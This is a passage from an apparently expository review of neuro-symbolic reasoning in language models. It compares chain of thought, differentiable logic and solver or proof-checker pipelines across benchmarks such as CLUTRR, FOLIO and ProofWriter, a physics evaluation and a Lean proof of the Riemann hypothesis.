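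Solution length only partly explained the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that its training data contained few examples of the harder river crossings.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests measured the wrong thing. River crossings with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three have no solution, yet the models were marked wrong for not solving them. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which re-examined two of the puzzles, notes the same flaw. Lawsen also pointed out that a model with 99.99% accuracy on each token would write 10,000 tokens without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Some models stopped partway and wrote that they were doing so to avoid an overly long answer.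 When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, several models did very well, though he ran few trials.

The point about impossible puzzles is clearly right, but the other points only partly answer the Apple study. By Lawsen's own estimate, the models had room to write out the moves for 12 or 13 disks, but most failed before nine. A correct program shows that the model has learned the procedure, but an ordinary computer then carries it out. That supports giving a general model a separate exact program, the other rival to differentiable logic.

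Later tests give mixed results. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) repeats the number-choosing task from Dziri and colleagues, with the procedure included in the question, and also uses a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi with scrambled labels to prevent models from recalling a memorised solution. Accuracy still fell as the answers grew longer, but along the curve expected from small random errors adding up. This suggests that the models were following the right procedure but made occasional mistakes in carrying it out. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), whose list of models includes OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, however, reports a sharp collapse on long versions of such puzzles.

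Results are better on Blocks World, another of Apple's puzzles, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeed on it. It also reports that 3.0 Pro's reasoning gets longer in proportion to the complexity of the plan, whereas effort shrank in the Apple study.

These tests date from April 2026 or earlier, so they don't cover the stronger models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in September. Few 2026 scores on the multiplication and house puzzles seem to have been published. On this evidence, better training had removed some of the well-known failures but had not yet made models reliable at carrying out very long procedures exactly.

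### Adding depth without adding text

A depth-recurrent transformer can also get around a fixed number of layers without writing out steps. It passes its vectors through the same block of layers repeatedly, so it can do more rounds of updating on a harder problem. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Hung-Hsuan Chen (2026) tested small networks of this kind, each with a repeated core of under a million parameters. To keep the repetition stable, each network starts training with a setting that preserves about 88% of its previous state at every round. Training scores only the answer after the last round.

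In one task, the recurrent network had to determine whether a path of arrows led from one point in a graph to another. It trained on paths of up to five hops. With enough rounds, it answered perfectly on paths of up to eight hops, while an ordinary transformer scored 77% at six hops and fell to chance by eight. The recurrent network needed one round per hop and performed at chance with one round fewer. At ten hops it failed regardless of the number of rounds. A wider version averaged 84% at ten hops, but no version succeeded at twelve.

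This is real generalisation to longer chains, but the network had considerable help from a built-in mask that let each point draw information only from points joined to it. The structure of the problem was therefore already part of the network. The results were weaker on a task closer to CLUTRR, in which the network read shuffled sentences about parents and children and judged whether a stated relationship was correct. After training on chains of up to five hops, it scored at least 66% at six and seven hops, but by nine it was close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing. An ordinary transformer with about four times as many parameters did slightly better on this kind of task.

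In a further experiment, Chen trained the network by scoring its answer after every round. The network then reached 65% on twelve-hop paths after a single round, even though the mask prevented information from travelling that far. Rewarding early answers had evidently taught it to guess from a statistical clue, perhaps the number of arrows in the graph, and it no longer learned to solve ten-hop paths.

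### Symbols that nobody programmed

Test scores alone can't show whether a network handles a problem's structure or relies on clues like these. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) examined the vectors inside ordinary networks to see whether they encode symbols in positions, as a logical formula or a sentence diagram does.

Their test uses a scheme that one of them, Paul Smolensky, introduced in 1987. Each item in a structure, called a filler, has a vector *f*, and each position, called a role, has a vector *r*. Multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other gives a grid of numbers, *f* ⊗ *r*, that stands for "this item in this position". The whole structure is the sum of these grids, which a fixed transformation then turns into a single vector:

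vector = *W*(Σ *f* ⊗ *r*) + *b*

For example, let "cats" be (1, 0), "dogs" be (0, 1), "subject" be (1, 0) and "object" be (0, 1). Adding the word vectors gives (1, 1) for both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". With roles included, the first sentence gives a grid with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second gives rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the two stay distinct.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the vectors of small networks trained to rearrange lists, and of seven large language models. They studied one of the seven, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, in the most detail, using six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms (short logical deductions), predicting the output of computer code, and three ways of rewriting sentences. They replaced the model's own vectors for the variable part of each question, in every layer, with vectors calculated from the formula. The model's accuracy hardly changed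 when it answered from these substitutes, with a largest gap of 2.36 percentage points on any task.

The researchers also edited the structure to see whether the output would change to match. Given −2 + 3 × −4, the model should answer −14. They subtracted the part of the vectors that stood for "3" in its position and added the part for "8", so the model should then answer −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. Other edits moved an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%, which shows that the model uses this structure when it produces an answer.

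Symbol-like structure appeared in every model tested, which counts against the view that neural networks make symbols unnecessary. Since nobody built that structure in, the result also undercuts the argument that developers must supply symbols by hand, and it weakens Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection that networks have no parts they can rearrange. McCoy and colleagues take a position in between, that networks approximate symbol systems without exactly becoming them. One piece of evidence is that a separate program reconstructed complex sentences with 71% accuracy from GPT-OSS's vectors, but with 96% accuracy from the formula's cleaner versions of those vectors.

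The result is limited evidence about logical inference because the formula describes how the model stores a question, and McCoy and colleagues leave open how later parts of the network use what is stored. A model could represent two premises perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusion. GPT-OSS got only 76% of the syllogisms right, and it scored roughly the same with the substitute vectors. The researchers also had to propose the roles themselves, using tasks simple enough for them to guess the roles.

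Symbol-like storage also doesn't guarantee systematic generalisation. In earlier experiments, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject often made mistakes when it appeared as the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may form orderly representations only for combinations in their training data. A reasoner with explicit rules doesn't have this problem once it has the right concepts.

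### Perfect scores and the tools behind them

The most striking evidence for this view comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems are far harder than any of these tests. In July 2026, AI systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, earned perfect scores on that year's contest, according to the AFP story *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (ABC Color, 2026). Each of the six problems requires a full proof, so a lucky final answer earns little. A year earlier, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each scored 35 out of 42.

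The two perfect scores are different kinds of evidence. Huawei entered a system built for the contest. Zhong (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌*, reports that it translated problems into a formal representation and could use outside tools for symbolic calculation and drawing geometric figures, which makes it closer to a general model with a solver than to a neural model alone. Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote, used the model dots-note-3.0. The journalist Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, describes it as the lightest of a family of three but doesn't say whether it had tools. It could be the better example of unaided neural reasoning, but only if it worked without them.

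*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations in physics, collected from specialists. Most would take a world expert about a day or less. Each requires adapting known techniques to a new case and has an answer that is hard to guess. One problem is to calculate a quantity in a four-dimensional model of gravity, where the published work covers five dimensions, so a solver must find the right equations, adapt them, and then compute the answer numerically. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. In several cases, Chandra and colleagues first marked the model's answer wrong, then found that the error was in the human solution.

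GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each still solved 46 without internet access, so they didn't depend on looking up the relevant papers. (Chandra and colleagues think the models have memorised much of the literature.) But both versions of the test let the models write and run code. Each model took each version only once, so small differences between scores mean little.

Because GPT-6 Astra used code, this is weak evidence that a neural network can carry out every step itself, but much better evidence against the claim that these problems need hand-built logic. Nobody gave the model a list of concepts or rules for each branch of physics. It chose the equations and wrote the programs it needed, and the computer did the exact arithmetic. An advocate of differentiable logic could fairly reply that exact calculation still happened outside the network, although it happened in ordinary,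 non-differentiable software that the model had learned when to use.

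## The case for a general model with a separate solver or proof checker

The other rival view is that systems should use exact logical inference without training a network through it. Its supporters point out that large models can already turn text and images into concepts, so developers may not need a differentiable reasoner to teach a network to do this. A pretrained model translates the problem for a conventional solver or, in mathematics, writes a complete proof for a separate program to check.

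Chen favours this approach, mainly because it keeps the language model's other abilities, such as recalling facts about almost any subject. Chen also argues that a network of logic gates becomes harder to interpret as it grows. But Chen's preference is based more on argument than on scores, because the two systems Chen built were never tested on the same task. The gate network classified census and medical records, while the solver system answered general-knowledge questions.

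### From a question to an exact answer

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) is an early and influential version of this design. It gives a language model the grammar of a formal language and a few examples, and the model translates the question into that language. A solver computes the answer, and a last step puts the result back into ordinary terms. The system uses four solvers for different kinds of problem. One of them, Prover9, derives conclusions in first-order logic, a formal language that can express statements about all or some members of a group.

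Suppose the question is "Mia finished above Leo. Tom finished below Leo. Who came last?" If 1 stands for first place, a correct translation is:

- mia, leo and tom are different whole numbers from 1 to 3
- mia < leo
- tom > leo

The only arrangement that fits is Mia, Leo, Tom, so the solver returns Tom.

If the model leaves out a bracket, the solver can't run the translation and returns an error message. Logic-LM then prompts the model for a correction, giving it the faulty formula, the error message and some examples of common mistakes. This repeats until the formula runs or the model has used up its allowed attempts.

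Now suppose the model confuses "below" with "above" and writes tom < leo. Two arrangements fit, Mia-Tom-Leo and Tom-Mia-Leo, and Leo is last in both. The solver therefore returns Leo without an error message, so the correction step never starts. The answer is wrong even though every inference is valid. Pan and colleagues found GPT-4 making this same mistake.

In their measurements, error messages helped little with mistakes of meaning. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, the share of GPT-4's translations that ran rose from 79.9% to 85.8% after correction, while accuracy on those that ran went from 80.4% to 79.9%. On problems from law-school admission tests, the share that ran rose from 32.6% to 39.8%, while accuracy on those fell from 60.0% to 58.8%.

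### What the solver adds and what translation loses

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a newer model, GPT-5.4, in *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning*. The table shows their results beside those of Pan and colleagues for GPT-4. PrOntoQA tests deductions about invented categories, ProofWriter consists of computer-generated facts and rules, and LogicalDeduction contains ordering puzzles like the one about Mia, Leo and Tom.

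| Test | GPT-4, chain of thought | GPT-4, Logic-LM | GPT-5.4, chain of thought | GPT-5.4, Logic-LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 98.8% | 83.2% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| ProofWriter | 68.1% | 79.7% | 87.1% | 95.0% |
| FOLIO | 70.6% | 78.9% | 74.5% | 76.4% |
| LogicalDeduction | 75.3% | 87.6% | 76.6% | 88.7% |

The solver helped GPT-5.4 on all four tests, though by less than two points on FOLIO, which has the most natural wording. But Wang and colleagues limited the model to 1,000 tokens per answer and told it to avoid long explanations. Longer reasoning would probably have raised the model's unaided scores, so these results may overstate the solver's advantage.

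The gain seems to come from the solver, not from writing in logic. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar system built around Prover9. The language model writes ten translations, and the system takes the most common result. When the model wrote the formulas but drew the conclusion itself, it generally did no better than when it answered directly. Wang and colleagues similarly found that GPT-5.4 scored lower on every test when it reasoned in formal notation than when it reasoned in English.

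With GPT-4, LINC scored 98.3% on ProofWriter, 26 points higher than the same model using chain of thought. On FOLIO, LINC scored 72.5% and chain of thought scored 75.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues reported that Logic-LM, using the same family of model, made a clear gain on FOLIO, perhaps partly because it switches to chain of thought when a translation won't run. About a fifth of the FOLIO problems needed that fallback, so Logic-LM's score there doesn't reflect the solver alone.

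Many of LINC's mistakes came from information that the translation left out. One example includes the rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and the fact that Harry read *Walden*. Any reader assumes that Harry is a person, but the formulas didn't include this, so Prover9 returned "uncertain". In another example, the text describes a man as a Nazi German politician. The model turned that description into a single symbol, so Prover9 could not derive that he was German.

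Errors like these make a system less likely to answer "true" or "false." When LINC gave one of those answers on FOLIO, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for chain of thought. But it correctly answered only 60% of the problems whose answer was true or false, while chain of thought got 75%. That trade is attractive if a wrong answer is much worse than no answer, but it depends on translations losing facts more often than they reverse them. Olausson and colleagues found that translations rarely added false information, but they used short, tidy statements and warn that longer passages would be harder to translate.

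Translation can lose more accuracy than the solver adds, as Chen's results show. Chen's solver system answered 54.5% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 60.6% for chain of thought. The system failed to produce an answer for only 1.5% of questions, so Chen blames translations that ran but had the wrong meaning. For example, one statement might give a date as "1519" and another as "16th century", which the solver could not compare. The system used small language models, and a current model would presumably make fewer such mistakes.

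Wang and colleagues try to make the solver more tolerant. The system weights each translated statement by the language model's confidence when writing it. If the statements contradict one another, the system keeps the consistent set with the greatest total weight. If several answers remain possible, the solver searches for a missing fact that would decide between them, such as "Harry is a person", and the model checks whether the text or common sense supports it. With GPT-5.4, the full system scored 98.6% on ProofWriter and 78.1% on FOLIO, a few points above Logic-LM. It would still miss the error about Tom, because tom < leo contradicts nothing and leaves only one possible answer.

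### A direct comparison with trained systems

These studies compare solvers with unaided language models. Choosing between solvers and differentiable logic requires a different comparison. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison on five tasks. One of the researchers, Mayur Naik, helped design Scallop, so the criticism of trained systems comes partly from someone who builds them.

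Stein and colleagues kept the reasoning program the same and changed how the system gets its concepts. In the trained systems, Scallop and ISED, a network learns concepts from final answers. ISED is a 2024 method that estimates a training signal by running an ordinary program on sampled concepts. In the prompted systems, a pretrained model given instructions and a few examples names the concepts without further training. These models included Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and smaller open models.

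The tasks included CLUTRR, which uses family stories, and CLEVR, which uses pictures of simple shapes. Sum5 asks for the sum of five handwritten digits, and HWF5 asks for the value of a handwritten formula with three digits and two operators. In Leaf, a decision tree from a plant database identifies a species from the edge, shape and texture of a leaf in a photograph. The last column of the table gives the lead that Stein and colleagues report for the trained system, where 0.01 means one percentage point.

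| Task | Best trained system | Best prompted model with a program | Trained minus prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum5 | Scallop, 97.5% | GPT-4o, 86.0% | +0.11 |
| HWF5 | Scallop, 96.6% | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 71.0% | +0.25 |
| CLUTRR | Scallop, 40.0% | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 79.0% | −0.39 |
| Leaf | ISED, 82.3% | GPT-4o, 50.9% | +0.31 |
| CLEVR | Scallop, 75.0% | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 90.0% | −0.15 |

The pretrained models did better on family stories and simple scenes, while the trained systems did better on handwriting and leaves. The gap on Sum5 reflects a fairly small difference in reading digits. If errors are independent and don't cancel out, a system that gets 86.0% of sums of five digits right reads about 97% of single digits correctly, compared with about 99.5% for Scallop.

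Stein and colleagues put more weight on the improvement with model size than on the gaps between prompted and trained systems. The largest prompted models overtook Scallop on CLUTRR and CLEVR. On CLEVR, the smallest Qwen model scored 25% and the largest 90%. On Sum5 and Leaf, the gap narrowed as the models grew, but the trained systems stayed ahead. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the handwriting gaps are probably smaller now. The Leaf gap is less certain to have shrunk, because the concepts are hard to see in the photographs.

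Stein and colleagues also argue that the trained systems' leads are partly illusory. They added 3% random noise to the images, too little to make them hard for a person to read. On HWF5, accuracy fell by 0.21 for the trained system and 0.06 for the prompted one. On Leaf, it fell by 0.11 and 0.06. Noise also pushed the trained system below the prompted one on Sum5. They conclude that the trained networks had fitted the peculiarities of their datasets. That seems right, but the trained systems would still be ahead on HWF5 and Leaf if those falls apply to the scores in the table.

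Stein and colleagues then looked at questions that Scallop got right and Gemini with a program got wrong. Scallop had the correct concepts in 0% of these cases on CLUTRR, 16% on Leaf and 14% on CLEVR. In one family story, Gemini extracted the right facts, but the program's rules couldn't derive an answer from them. Scallop's network supplied the false fact that Benjamin was Timothy's son, and the rules derived the correct answer from it. This resembles a reasoning shortcut, in which a network learns the wrong meanings for concepts but still gets correct answers in training.

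CLUTRR and CLEVR come with correct values for the concepts, but Leaf doesn't, so the researchers paid ten people to judge 45 cases in which Scallop and Gemini disagreed. The judges rejected Scallop's concept 58.8% of the time for the leaf's edge, 60.0% for its shape and 46.7% for its texture. They often disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.32 for edge, 0.34 for shape and only 0.05 for texture, where 0 is the level expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The Leaf result is therefore much weaker than the other two. All three results cover only questions that Gemini got wrong, so they can't show how often Scallop's concepts were wrong overall.

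People supplied the programs for both designs, so the task was easier than the one Logic-LM attempts. Stein and colleagues say the main remaining problem is choosing the concepts and writing the program, and they show an example in which ChatGPT wrote faulty code for a CLEVR question. They also concede that prompting will fail in specialised domains that the model's original training didn't cover. For these they recommend fine-tuning (further training on a small amount of relevant data), which they expect to be preferable to prompting in many other cases too. They see a use for small specialised models where computing power is limited.

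### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The largest success for a neural model paired with an exact checker came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. That is probably more Lean than people had ever written.

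Lean accepts a proof only if a small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from the definitions, the basic assumptions and the earlier steps. The kernel applies the same check whether a person or a model wrote the proof. But the kernel can have bugs, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in discoveries of such bugs in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. People who need certainty therefore run several checkers, since different programs are unlikely to share the same bug. Breitner had just written a checker that comes with a formal proof of its own reliability.

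The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as it appears in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, and several checkers accepted every step. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran separate checks and found that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. He later confirmed a version of about 76,000 lines that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had produced with Claude.

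The checkers made it possible to confirm within a day that a proof too long for anyone to read was correct, but they didn't explain the proof. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Rubinstein's draft guide of 22 November, written with AI help, is 265 pages long and still leaves thirteen intermediate claims for others to prove in ordinary mathematical language.

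A proof checker also can't tell whether a formal statement means what people intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles. But it allows the numbers to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. In that case no proof would compile. A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because its proof will pass. According to Xena, OpenAI released Lean code for 290 theorems in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code didn't even state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did.)

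The puzzle about Tom has the same weakness, but the Riemann hypothesis largely avoided it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis long before the proof, and experts had examined that statement. Most problems outside mathematics have no such statement. Even within mathematics, Xena points out that a recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, needs over 10,000 lines of new definitions.

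Like AlphaProof's successes, the proof is excellent evidence for exact symbolic checking but not for differentiable logic, because the kernel sends no gradient back to the network. Making the kernel differentiable would work against its purpose, because a proof with one false step may prove nothing. Claude also didn't need a programmer to encode the route to the proof as a set of rules. It produced the long argument with Alpöge's guidance, and a conventional program confirmed it.

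### Whether the model needs to learn through the logic

Advocates of training through the logic can reply that a fixed translator doesn't learn from the reasoner's errors. Suppose a pretrained model regularly misreads one person's handwritten 7 as a 1. The solver will keep adding the wrong digits without reporting an error, because the program itself runs correctly. Training through a differentiable reasoner could correct the misreading using only the correct totals. Scallop's lead on HWF5 shows how useful this can be when the task and the handwriting stay the same.

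ISED's results suggest that the quality of this training signal matters. ISED uses sampling instead of a gradient through the logic, so its program doesn't have to be differentiable. It did about as well as Scallop on Leaf but scored only 2.3% on HWF5, against Scallop's 96.6%, so sampling can apparently replace the gradient on some problems but fail badly on others.

The translator can still be trained when the solver is separate. Abductive learning already trains networks with conventional solvers, and reinforcement learning can reward a model when its translation leads to the right answer or its proof passes the checker. But rewarding correct final answers can also encourage wrong translations that happen to produce them, so this training could teach the same false concepts that Stein and colleagues found in Scallop.

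Another objection is that many inputs have no clean formal statement. The edge of a leaf may look partly smooth and partly toothed, and a smudged digit may be a 1 or a 7. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that not every problem is easy to express in first-order logic. Suppose the smudged digit looks more like a 1, but a rule requires it and a clear 2 to add up to 9. A system that commits to 1 before reasoning reaches a contradiction, while one that keeps both possibilities can conclude that the digit is a 7.

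This is a good argument for reasoning with probabilities, but a conventional probabilistic solver could do that too. The gradient matters only if someone wants to use the result to improve the model's reading.

Differentiable logic therefore seems most useful in the specialised domains where Stein and colleagues expect prompting to fail. Even there, if experts can label the concepts, developers can fine-tune a model on those labels and add an ordinary solver. The case for a differentiable reasoner is stronger when developers have only final answers to train on.

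## Whether an explicit reasoner stays accurate as inference chains grow

A question that spans ten stated relations takes nine compositions, each of which turns two relations into one. If a model gets each composition right 95% of the time, it gets all nine right about 63% of the time (0.95⁹). An exact reasoner makes no composition errors, but it still depends on ten facts from the perception network. If the network reads each fact correctly 95% of the time, all ten are right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A model that both reads the facts and composes them, with 95% accuracy at each step, makes no mistakes about 38% of the time (0.95¹⁹).

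On these numbers, exact reasoning raises accuracy from 38% to 60%, but the system could still get four in ten questions wrong. To answer 90% of ten-hop questions correctly, it would need a network that reads about 99% of facts correctly.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one mistake doesn't change the chance of another, but real errors can cluster. If a network misreads every fact in one confusing story out of twenty and reads the other nineteen perfectly, its accuracy is still 95% per fact, but it is also 95% per story. The calculation also assumes that a single mistake makes the answer wrong, although a system may catch the mistake or reach the right answer by luck.

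### Family stories with and without exact rules

Chen and Ma (2026), in *Reason Popper-ly*, separated the two kinds of loss on CLUTRR, the test of family relationships. They gave five language models stories of two to ten hops and compared three methods. In the first, the model writes a chain of thought and an answer without help. In the second, the model only lists the facts in the story, and a program finds a path between the two people and uses a table of rules to compose the relations along it. In the third, the model writes its own chain and a program checks each derived step against the same table. When a step breaks a rule, the program corrects it and the model rewrites everything that follows, and they repeat this until the program finds no violations.

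The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models. Qwen 3.5 is a small model with four billion parameters.

| Model and method | 2–3 hops | 4–5 hops | 6–7 hops | 8–10 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, alone | 89 | 78 | 68 | 60 |
| GPT-5.4, facts plus exact rules | 93 | 80 | 72 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4, step-by-step repair | 93 | 85 | 80 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, alone | 87 | 74 | 65 | 57 |
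| Claude Sonnet 4.6, facts plus exact rules | 89 | 76 | 71 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, step-by-step repair | 90 | 80 | 73 | 71 |
| Qwen 3.5, alone | 57 | 44 | 26 | 19 |
| Qwen 3.5, facts plus exact rules | 75 | 71 | 57 | 47 |
| Qwen 3.5, step-by-step repair | 73 | 73 | 67 | 62 |

Exact rules help every model at every length, and they help most on the longest chains. But even when a program does all the composing, GPT-5.4 scores 23 points lower on the longest stories than on the shortest. The opening calculation accounts for this drop fairly well. If errors are independent, a 70% success rate on nine-hop stories means the model extracts each fact correctly about 96% of the time.

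Repair beats exact composition on long chains, even though both use the same rules. Chen and Ma's explanation is that in exact composition, errors in extracting facts build up and break the path between the two people, whereas repair keeps whatever the model has already worked out correctly. For GPT-5.4 and Claude, the difference is no larger than the variation in scores between parts of the test, but it is much clearer for Qwen. Repair also gives a model more attempts and tells it what went wrong. Chen and Ma did not test a model that only got more attempts, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

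The experiment favours the rules in two ways. The models working alone had a single attempt in a prescribed format and might have done better with room to check their work. The rule table was also as good as it could be, because after a program learned rules from two-hop stories, Chen and Ma filled any gaps from the benchmark's own rules. The results therefore measure the value of applying correct rules exactly, and a system that had to find its own rules might gain less.

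About three-quarters of the errors the checker found for GPT-5.4 and Claude came from using a relation in the wrong direction. For example, a story may call Mildred the daughter of Gerald, while a chain from Gerald to Mildred needs the relation "father". Only 16% of GPT-5.4's errors and 4% of Claude's came from combining the right relations by the wrong rule. For the small models, that share was 43% to 49%. The large models could evidently combine family relations but lost track of their direction, which ordinary software is very good at tracking.

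None of this requires differentiable logic, because the rule table is a fixed lookup and no model learned through it. Current models may stay accurate on longer chains than GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 did, since those two are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which did very well on the physics calculations.

### Deductions of up to seventeen steps

CLUTRR stops at ten hops. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models...*, compared unaided models with models that translate problems for a solver, on deductions of up to 17 steps. (They are a different team from the one that tested Logic-LM with GPT-5.4.)

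The first tests were three established benchmarks, including ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, whose problems need at most five steps. Adding a solver changed the average accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 by less than one percentage point. On ProofWriter, GPT-5 scored 98.6% without the solver and 98.7% with it. This suggests that much of the solver's apparent advantage in the Logic-LM comparison came from the 1,000-token limit used there.

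Wang, Seggoju and Paschke then generated harder problems whose answers could be true, false or uncertain. The last two columns of the table combine the scores they report separately for true and false problems, and leave out problems whose correct answer was "uncertain".

| Steps needed | Chain of thought, all problems | Solver, all problems | Chain of thought, true or false only | Solver, true or false only |
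|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95% | 96% | 93% | 94% |
| 3–5 | 90% | 91% | 83% | 85% |
| 6–9 | 79% | 84% | 67% | 75% |
| 10–13 | 67% | 75% | 51% | 63% |
| 14–17 | 59% | 74% | 36% | 57% |

The solver and chain of thought were practically equal on problems of up to five steps. Beyond that the solver did better, and chain of thought declined more steeply than its overall scores suggest. Even on the deepest problems, it got 94% of the "uncertain" answers right, perhaps because a model that can't find a proof tends to answer "uncertain". When a proof existed, it was right only 36% of the time, barely better than picking one of the three answers at random.

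The solver makes no more mistakes at 17 steps than at two. Its scores fall on longer problems because the model has more statements to translate, and it may give the same property two names or apply a rule to the wrong person. Wang and colleagues treat the solver's advantage as an upper bound because they generated the text from logical formulas, which probably makes it easier to turn back into formulas. They also discarded problems on which a language model's answer disagreed with the solver's. This probably removed some problems that models find hard, which may have favoured chain of thought.

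### Learning long chains without learning the rules

A model can handle long inference chains without having learned the rules they are made of. Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki (2025) demonstrated this in *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*, using syllogisms built from statements such as "all a are b" and "no b are c". They gave models a list of about 40 such statements, with invented words in place of the letters, and a conclusion that followed from some of them. The models had to pick exactly the statements needed to prove it.

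They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and a much smaller Google model, T5, on this task. Some versions were trained on chains of every length, others without the shortest chains or without the longest. The table gives accuracy on the shortest and longest chains.

| Model | Longest chains: seen in training | Longest chains: not seen | Shortest chains: seen in training | Shortest chains: not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
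| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 82% | 98% | 76% |
| T5 | 79% | 80% | 99% | 84% |

Leaving short chains out of training hurt performance considerably, while leaving out long ones made almost no difference. A person who can show that all a are d through b and c can also show that all a are c, because the shorter proof is part of the longer one. The trained models often couldn't do this, which suggests that they had learned the overall shape of long proofs rather than the individual steps.

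Part of GPT-4o-mini's drop is harmless, because it often included statements that the proof didn't need. Counting those answers as correct adds about nine points. But most of the remaining wrong answers included statements that weren't on the list. Both models are also old by current standards, so the experiment is better evidence of what models learn from this kind of training than of what the best models can do.

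Vargas Guzmán and colleagues propose using a neural network only to suggest which statements to try. A conventional prover first looks for a proof among the suggestions and, if it fails, searches the full list. A bad suggestion then slows the search but can't produce a wrong answer, however long the chain. In the paper's 2026 conference version, they report that even fairly small networks keep the search efficient. The guarantee is this strong because every sentence in the task translates directly into a formula, so the prover never receives a mistranslated statement.

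### A neural layer that composes relations exactly

*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) describes a network that does learn the individual rules. The network uses a modified form of attention, the operation that transformers use to weight other tokens by their relevance to the current one. Standard attention scores every candidate token and mixes the candidates using weights that depend on the scores. The best candidate's weight shrinks as more candidates are added. If it scores 5 points more than each of the others, its weight is e⁵/(e⁵ + 15), or 91%, when there are 15 others, but only 13% when there are 1,000. A network that works on small problems can therefore fail on large ones even though its scores still rank the candidates correctly.

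Mohsenvand's layer keeps a record for every ordered pair of people instead of one for each person. To update the record for *a* and *b*, it considers every third person *k* and applies two learned yes-or-no tests, one to the pair (*a*, *k*) and one to the pair (*k*, *b*). It then counts how many people pass both:

N(*a*, *b*) = Σₖ A(*a*, *k*) × B(*k*, *b*)

Here A and B equal 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If both tests check for "is a parent of", a count above zero means that *a* is a grandparent of *b*. The layer compares such counts with each other and passes on only the yes-or-no results. It repeats this several times, rebuilding the records from the original input and these results, so small numerical errors can't build up. Each round can join two chains found in earlier rounds, so in principle four rounds are enough for a chain of 16 relations.

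The layer learns only from final answers. A yes-or-no test has no useful slope for training, because a small change in its input usually leaves the output the same. Mohsenvand therefore computes answers with the exact test but adjusts the weights using the slope of a smooth curve.

On CLUTRR, the layer first received the correct facts of each story instead of the text. After training on short chains, it correctly answered all 826 test stories with five to ten relations, and in each of six runs it recovered exactly the benchmark's 62 composition rules. Mohsenvand had tried four earlier versions of the training method on the same stories, which scored from 6.7% to 98.8%, so the perfect score did not come from a blind test.

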